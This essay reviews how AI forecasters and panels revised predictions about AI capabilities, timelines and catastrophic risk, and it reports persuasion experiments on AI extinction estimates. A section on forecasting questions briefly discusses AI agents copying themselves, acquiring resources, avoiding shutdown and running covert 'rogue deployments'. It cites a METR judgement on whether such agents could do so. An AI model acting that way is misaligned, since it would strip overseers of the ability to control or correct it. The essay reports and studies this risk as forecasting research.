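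According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 had expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. If the solution holds, it came less than two years after the survey instead of about thirty. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

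Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and sits on the panel, had given the same kind of event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He attributes the error partly to expecting a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. The gap turned out to be small. Few people foresaw this, though he credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with doing so in July 2025.

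The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is "technology of the century", like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. The superforecasters, whose counterparts in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI most, moved about twice as far as the experts and ended up close to them. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

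In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase they forecast for the rest of the year appeared in METR's data within three weeks.

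Their longer-range forecasts remained cautious. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. AGI here meant a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Including the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100, the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057. News stories may well leave out the "if it happened" and report that "experts expect AGI in 2050".

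In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated risks, and most of the estimates cannot be checked for decades. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This came close to resolving the question, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it did not count because the models were already public.

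### Who came closest

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. Some of his own panel forecasts were among the clearest misses.

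| Forecast | Forecast value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most panellists) | 3 hours | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
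| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 (most panellists) | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's 32% was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. Seven months earlier, the median respondent to the AI 2025 survey had forecast 40% for a date one year sooner. The survey's respondents were younger and less senior than the panel's experts, but they followed AI closely and were more accurate on this test.

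Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling, it will reach 32% after another eighteen months, but a forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 10%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. His account fits the results of the 2022 tournament, where a formula that extended trends did better than most people.

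The comparison is less certain for company leaders than for panels, because leaders seldom say precisely what they mean or how likely it is. The website AI Forecast Ledger grades them much more harshly than the comparison does. By September 2026 it had marked four of its five settled predictions as missed. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code within months. The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Both assessments can be right, because a forecast that comes true six months late counts as a miss on a site that grades by the deadline, but may still be closer than a panel's forecast that was three years too slow. The site also picks the most prominent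 claims, which are probably bolder than average.

The most ambitious of these predictions is still open. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published later that year, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this prediction testable. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could carry out AI research with essentially no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of any given company, and perform most remote white-collar jobs. He would consider the prediction false if AI clearly could do none of these things by July 2027.

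Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by March 2027 at about 6%. He reasoned that it would require AI to fully automate research engineering by about December 2026. METR's trend implied that AI would fall far short of that, completing tasks that take people about 16 hours with 50% reliability and three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. He doubted that AI's help with its own development would speed up progress enough, early enough, to close the gap. A sudden breakthrough could close it, but he thought such breakthroughs came about once a decade.

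Part of Greenblatt's argument relied on a trend that has proved too slow. METR's data showed the 80% horizon passing three hours in May 2026, more than seven months ahead of that trend. In hindsight, 6% looks somewhat low, though an AI that can do three-hour tasks is still a long way from one that can replace a research team. Greenblatt also observed that a forecaster who says 50% should be wrong half the time, so one failure would not discredit Anthropic. He asked only that people who believed the prediction admit it if it fails.

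Predictions about when AI would match the best human forecasters were among the quickest to be tested. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that Nate Silver said it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably already matched them on the institute's own test. On Metaculus, ten professionals still led a team of the ten best AI systems that summer, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the lead too small to distinguish from chance.

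In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) cites the tournament results and the open mathematical problems AI had solved, which had removed his reason for doubting that models could produce new insights. He also works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he had other reasons to notice their progress, but the tournament scores are public.

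### Whether the tests exaggerate

A sceptic could accept these results but argue that forecasters underestimated only test scores, not AI progress more broadly. Benchmarks use well-defined tasks with quick, clear answers. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, for example, gives a model a few self-contained problems, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. The Anthropic employees Greenblatt cites thought their model sped them up by only 20% to 40%, although it was already writing a large share of their code.

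Cotra's scoring of her ten predictions for 2026 supports part of the objection. For each of five kinds of ability, she had chosen one task she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. By August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and earned perfect marks at the Olympiad. It was nowhere near planning a wedding for a hundred guests, and she couldn't tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party. She judged that AI was passing her milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. But she did not automatically raise her estimates for more extreme outcomes, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and she noted that those suit AI best.

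Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. The AI 2025 respondents, who were more bullish than almost anyone, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue. The scenario put the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It has otherwise run ahead of events, and its authors estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of its pace, later revised to 75%.

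Revenue is evidence, beyond benchmark scores, that the models had become useful faster than forecasters expected, though some firms buy tools in the hope of a benefit that never comes. Use at work is weaker evidence of this. The panel forecast that 4% of work tasks would be done with AI. The actual share was 5.7%, which is still small and within Todd's own range.

Employment fits the sceptic's view better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Forecasters who expected AI to alarm the public quickly were wrong. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but about 0.6% did.

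The sceptic is therefore right that high scores do not soon lead to lost jobs or a political crisis, but would be wrong to claim that only the scores rose faster than expected. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same divide in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo foresaw that chatbots would reason by writing notes to themselves and then become agents, and he was close on the size of the largest training run. His predictions about politics and culture were mostly wrong. Extending a trend line worked well for the technology, but Nardo doubts that it will work for elections, wars and public opinion, which increasingly determine what happens with AI.

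## Experiments in which forecasters tried to persuade each other

People who publicly revise a forecast have often encountered new evidence, new colleagues and new arguments at the same time. A few experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the arguments. Researchers asked people to estimate the danger from AI, gave them arguments for a higher or lower estimate, and then asked again.

### The 2022 tournament

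The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, discussed earlier for its short-term forecasts, was also an experiment in persuasion. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts first forecast alone, then joined mixed teams and revised their forecasts during four months of discussion. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, teams would write explanations meant to persuade others, and the organisers offered prizes for good ones.

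Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. This gave superforecasters a reason to find out how worried the experts were, but not to agree with them.

The final median forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that need not kill everyone, they were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially moved the other, so the two must have started out about as far apart. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. When superforecasters had to assume that AGI or something similar would exist by 2070, their estimate of extinction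 more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%.

Karger and his colleagues think the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. They think it makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions too far in the future for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first point is weak support, because anyone who expects the danger to come from machines far more capable than today's should give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The second is better evidence that they mostly heard from people who shared their views. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote afterwards that he had mostly forgotten that some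 smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and had come unprepared to argue with them.

Other people blamed the conditions. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant noticed that his team wrote less and less as the months passed. The essayist Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI and could not absorb them alongside a dozen other topics.

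### Eight weeks with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with a smaller study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting theories design a test of them together (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, 2025).

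The institute picked 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from the tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had argued their case well. It also picked 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. These were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute began its search for them with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

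The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. Every two weeks a sceptic and a concerned participant met on a video call, where each had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics had extra reading, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why this century could be the most important in history, and they could question risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

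Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate, start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate, end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate, start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
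| Mean estimate, end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The medians ended five points closer, and nearly all of that came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out, and one of these three had dropped from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. A fourth moved some probability to an AI takeover that fell outside the study's definition of catastrophe, and a fifth gave no reason. Only the sixth gave a reason that seems to have come from the debate, a better idea of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

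Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't seem to explain this. In a closing survey, concerned participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long chains of theory. Sceptics correctly reported the concerned group's worries that nobody knows how to give an AI reliably safe goals and that competition makes developers careless. But people can repeat an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

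The two groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

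### One question worked through

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. They and the participants collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. Their estimate for a "no" can be calculated from these numbers and their present estimate, because the present estimate must equal the average of the "yes" and "no" estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer.

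The strongest question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, this question would have narrowed their disagreement more than any other.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
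|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging Blake's and Yael's odds of a yes gives a joint probability of about 22%. They should therefore expect a gap of 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or roughly 21.7 points, once the answer is known, which is one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

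A yes would leave Blake and Yael further apart in percentage points than before. The gap is expected to narrow because both think a no is more likely, and a no would reassure Yael. The median sceptic would respond to a yes more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. Under the rule from Carlsmith's essay, a person at 0.1% who reasons consistently can give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

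No single question explained more than about 5% to 10% of the gap between the two sides. Participants did not forecast how their views would change if several surprising events happened together, so a combination could move them further. Some popular topics, including whether AI would lift American growth above 4% a year, had no value for the median person on either side.

For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not move. The sceptics would move if the median superforecaster reached 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants assume that people they respect have learned something, but the researchers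 could not rule out plain deference.

### What has happened to the questions since

The METR question has not clearly been answered. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the ability and a motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people knowing. But Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's judgement that agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating. The question requires all three abilities, and evading deactivation is the one most in doubt.

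Even a clear yes may not change forecasters' views as expected. A sceptic with the alias James said in advance that the abilities might be present "only barely" and that finding them would lead people to improve safeguards. Zoe, who was on the concerned side, would have been slightly less worried after a yes, because it would mean that testers were good enough to catch the behaviour.

Another question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, so the answer is almost certainly yes. The sceptics had said that a yes would leave their estimate of the risk from AI at 0.12%, and the concerned group's median estimate was 20% if the answer was yes and about 24% if it was no. So by their own account, participants who badly underestimated AI's progress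 in mathematics had almost no reason to become more afraid of AI.

### Showing people an argument

People who haven't spent 80 hours on AI risk might be easier to persuade. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, and reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one argument, and estimated the chance again.

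AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* lists the ten real arguments. One is that AI will be like a second species and will dominate humans as humans dominate orangutans. Another is that AI could speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies. An eleventh text, included as a control, contained only the argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

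In the main round, 20% of people (about 100) raised their estimates, 15% (about 75) lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The difference between the number who went up and the number who went down could plausibly be due to chance. For the real arguments, the average estimate rose by 1.3 points, from 24%. Respondents also rated the music text the third most compelling of the eleven texts, which suggests that many of them were not judging the arguments closely.

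In an earlier round, 40 people saw counterarguments printed under each argument, and 21 lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. The argument from expert opinion, that experts often put the risk at around 5%, was the least effective at raising estimates. The median respondent had started at 11%, so the experts' figure may well have been reassuring.

A public talk had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin raised objections with him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming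 AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. The rest of the pattern is clearer, but the study had no control group and the speaker co-wrote it. People who had just heard him may also have felt they ought to sound more worried. The organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, which could have changed how much people thought they had known.

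Neither team followed up with its respondents weeks later, so nobody knows how long these changes lasted. Before the Harvard talk, respondents who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of respondents who had heard little. If each exposure left a lasting rise of ten points, those who had heard more should have started higher. The effect may fade, or the newcomers who chose to attend a talk with that title may already have been unusually worried.

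### Stubborn or already informed

On a charitable reading, forecasters changed their minds so little because they had already taken the arguments into account and had no reason to move on hearing them again. The Harvard results fit this explanation, since the people who knew least changed their minds most. So does the 2023 study, in which both sides could easily summarise each other's positions.

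People who know the same arguments still make forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 150, so differences in familiarity with them can't explain the gap. If the participants had regarded each other as equally good judges, their disagreement would have been a reason to move toward the middle. Eleven of the 22 moved that way, but at least three of them attributed the change to outside events, and most of the gap remained. Giving so little weight to the other side's experts looks stubborn unless there is a good reason to distrust them.

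The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that multi-step theories were much use in forecasting. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Another week of discussion is unlikely to change such starting assumptions. The sceptics' assumption worked well for forecasting geopolitics but poorly for AI test scores, so they have some reason to hold it less firmly. That does not show that the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe is right, because AI could progress quickly without causing a disaster.

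The 2023 study was also small, and its design may have encouraged participants to keep their original views. The institute chose 11 people for each side because they disagreed, and Blake, the sceptic in the worked example, wrote about a "risk-concerned team" and a "risk-skeptic team" as if the two sides were competing. Participants earned the same hourly pay whether or not they changed their minds. But the 2022 tournament was nearly eight times as large, did not select people for their views on AI, and also ended with the two sides about as far apart as they began.

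## Forecasters who published each revision and its reasons

Some forecasters have published each new date they predicted, along with their reasons. These records follow individuals, whereas surveys record how a group's answers change. They also cover more time than the persuasion experiments, which followed people for a few months at most. The fullest record covers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Lifland assembled it in early 2026 from old posts, tweets and survey answers. Where he could not remember why he had changed a forecast, he said so.

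### Kokotajlo's dates

In this record, AGI means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The group's 2026 updates mostly forecast when two earlier milestones will arrive. An *automated coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

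| When stated | Even odds by | Milestone | Reason or circumstance on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | Human–machine parity | None |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | HLMI | None |
| November 2020 | 2030 | "Point of no return" | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | Had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | An argument by two colleagues |
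| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | AGI | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI | None |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (was late 2029) | Automated coder | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | Automated coder | Three forecasting methods that agreed |
| November 2026 | Some time in 2027 (was end of 2028) | Superhuman AI researcher | METR's report on Anthropic |

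Lifland inferred the 2070 date, which Kokotajlo never named, from the 30% chance of human–machine parity by 2040 that Kokotajlo gave on Metaculus in 2018. He inferred the 2050 date discussed earlier in the same way, from a probability for 2040. Assuming a constant yearly chance would give about 2061 instead of 2070, and 2047 instead of 2050. The only firm change in the early record is therefore that Kokotajlo's probability for 2040 rose from 30% to 40%.

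Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI. He may have seen unreleased systems there, since GPT-4 came out only in March 2023, or he may have picked up his colleagues' expectations. At the time, he wrote only that his timelines had "shortened somewhat".

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 until January 2025, and the scenario took its date from that forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the group had begun drafting in early 2024. By the time it published, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch announcement, gave the same reason and added that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that other team members had later medians. A published scenario can therefore lag behind its writers' opinions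 because rewriting it is tedious.

Between February 2025 and January 2026 his median moved about three and a half years later. The passing of a year without AGI would account for roughly one of those years. In February 2025 he credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master existing benchmarks and then added time for each gap between the benchmarks and real work. He also admitted that he probably found it convincing because events, especially the slowdown in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text), had already changed his intuitions.

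In April 2026 Kokotajlo reversed direction and moved his forecast earlier. The January and April rows show December 2030 and mid-2028, but those dates are for different milestones. For the automated coder alone, his date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the changes to METR's new version of its time-horizon measurements, its tests of several new models, and Kokotajlo's decision to cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

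He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This brings the date forward by about six months at his new doubling time, since a factor of three is about 1.6 doublings. The April revision was therefore based partly on a measured trend and partly on his impression of one model.

The group also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated AI research was close. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then, so the fact that some do expect it must count slightly in favour. This reasoning is sound but limited, and the group noted that many other researchers expected an automated coder later.

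### Deference in the August forecast

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lets readers estimate how much other people's opinions affected a forecast date. Its simplest method starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. That quantity must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

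Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The same calculation with 3.6 months gives a date around the end of 2027, so his deference added up to half a year to this estimate. His final date was November 2027 rather than May 2028 because he used a fuller model that allows for AI speeding up its own development, and because he gave weight to two other methods and to the scenario's track record.

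He was struck that the three methods, based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons, produced nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and in the same update the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming its existing views. In August the group also slightly changed what it was forecasting. It had never settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and it now decided to assume that development would go as fast as was technically feasible. A forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would get an earlier date from this change alone.

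### Lifland's reasons, sorted

Lifland's revisions are easier to sort by cause because he gave a reason for nearly every one, or admitted he had forgotten it. In 2021 his median forecast was about 2060. At the time, he discounted the opinions of people in AI and AI safety because he thought those fields attract people who expect AGI soon.

| When | New median | New evidence | His own forecasting model | People around him |
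|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050 | MATH and MMLU scores well above his forecasts | | |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably fast progress such as GPT-4 | | Perhaps Ajeya Cotra's revised forecast |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | | | Time with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | High scores on RE-Bench | Early results sooner than he expected | |
| April 2025 | 2031 | | Two versions gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder | |
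| July 2025 | 2033 | Signs that AI tools could slow programmers down | Corrections to errors | |
| November 2025 | 2035 | | Early results from a new model | |

The first three changes moved his date 25 years earlier. He wrote down a clear reason at the time only for the first, citing the benchmark results. He is vague about the largest change, from 2050 to 2038, and thinks he moved "at least in part" because of the people he was around in mid-2024. He had stopped discounting the views of people he once considered a biased sample, though they may have been right.

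The last four changes are the best documented, and they almost cancel out. Lifland built a model, moved his forecast earlier when the model gave early dates, moved it later when he corrected the model, and ended in November 2025 at 2035, where he had been in mid-2024. A model's output follows from assumptions its maker already holds, so it is not new evidence about AI in the way a benchmark score is, and a coding error can change it as easily as a discovery can. When the April 2025 model gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, Lifland kept his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model, and he later thought that 2030 looked more accurate.

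The categories in the table are also hard to separate. Cotra's revision was another person's opinion, but she had published an argument for it, and someone who changes their mind after studying an argument has not merely followed the crowd. In 2026 Lifland moved his forecast earlier again. In April he gave even odds that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2030. In August he gave even odds for January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

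### Grading *AI 2027*

The group also revises its dates by measuring how fast events are moving compared with its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The average pace was 65%, later revised to about 75%, but the pace varied widely between predictions.

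The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at the same pace as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the group had published, because that curve contained an error. Forecasters could therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same measurements.

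Most averaging methods gave between 58% and 66%, but counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the higher figures less reliable.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while coding uplift, which is closer to real usefulness, was only 17% of its predicted level. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. The objection still identified a weakness, because the uplift part of the grade measured a revised starting point as well as slow progress. The uplift figure was low largely because the group had decided that uplift in early 2025 was smaller than it had thought.

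By August the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. It also recorded misses, such as a Chinese drive to merge its AI projects and public alarm about AI. Kokotajlo used the grade to make a rough forecast that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Because the scenario sets out a whole path, forecasters can use the grading to revise a date before any milestone arrives. The method's weakness is that the same people wrote the scenario, chose the measures and graded the results.

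### Cotra, Greenblatt and the Metaculus crowd

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She used the human brain and biological evolution as guides, then estimated when someone could afford that much computing. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because scaling up models had kept working and partly because she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative.

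Scott Alexander later thought Cotra's report had been close on spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about algorithms, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual gain makes training 3.7 times as efficient, while a 200% gain makes it 243 times as efficient. She had taken the low figure mainly from one paper about progress on a single image-recognition task.

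Her 2026 revisions had a narrower target, which made her errors easy to see. On 14 January she forecast what METR's 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. By 5 March, when she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That estimate was rough, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

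Cotra now guessed that AI agents' time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, well outside the range she had given seven weeks earlier. She revised her forecast after a measurement that supported a change in that direction. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check the new forecast, and suspected that time horizon stops being a meaningful concept at that length, because people would split a month of software work into smaller pieces anyway.

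Ryan Greenblatt's best-documented revision went the other way. He explained it in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Because he gave probabilities for fixed years, the passage of time does not distort the comparison.

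At the start of 2025, he had thought a sudden acceleration was quite possible, perhaps bringing 50% time horizons of eight hours by August. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but no big jump had followed. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but he suspected that OpenAI's o3 had provided a one-off boost. He expected them to double every 170 days from then on, which implied two-week horizons around the start of 2028.

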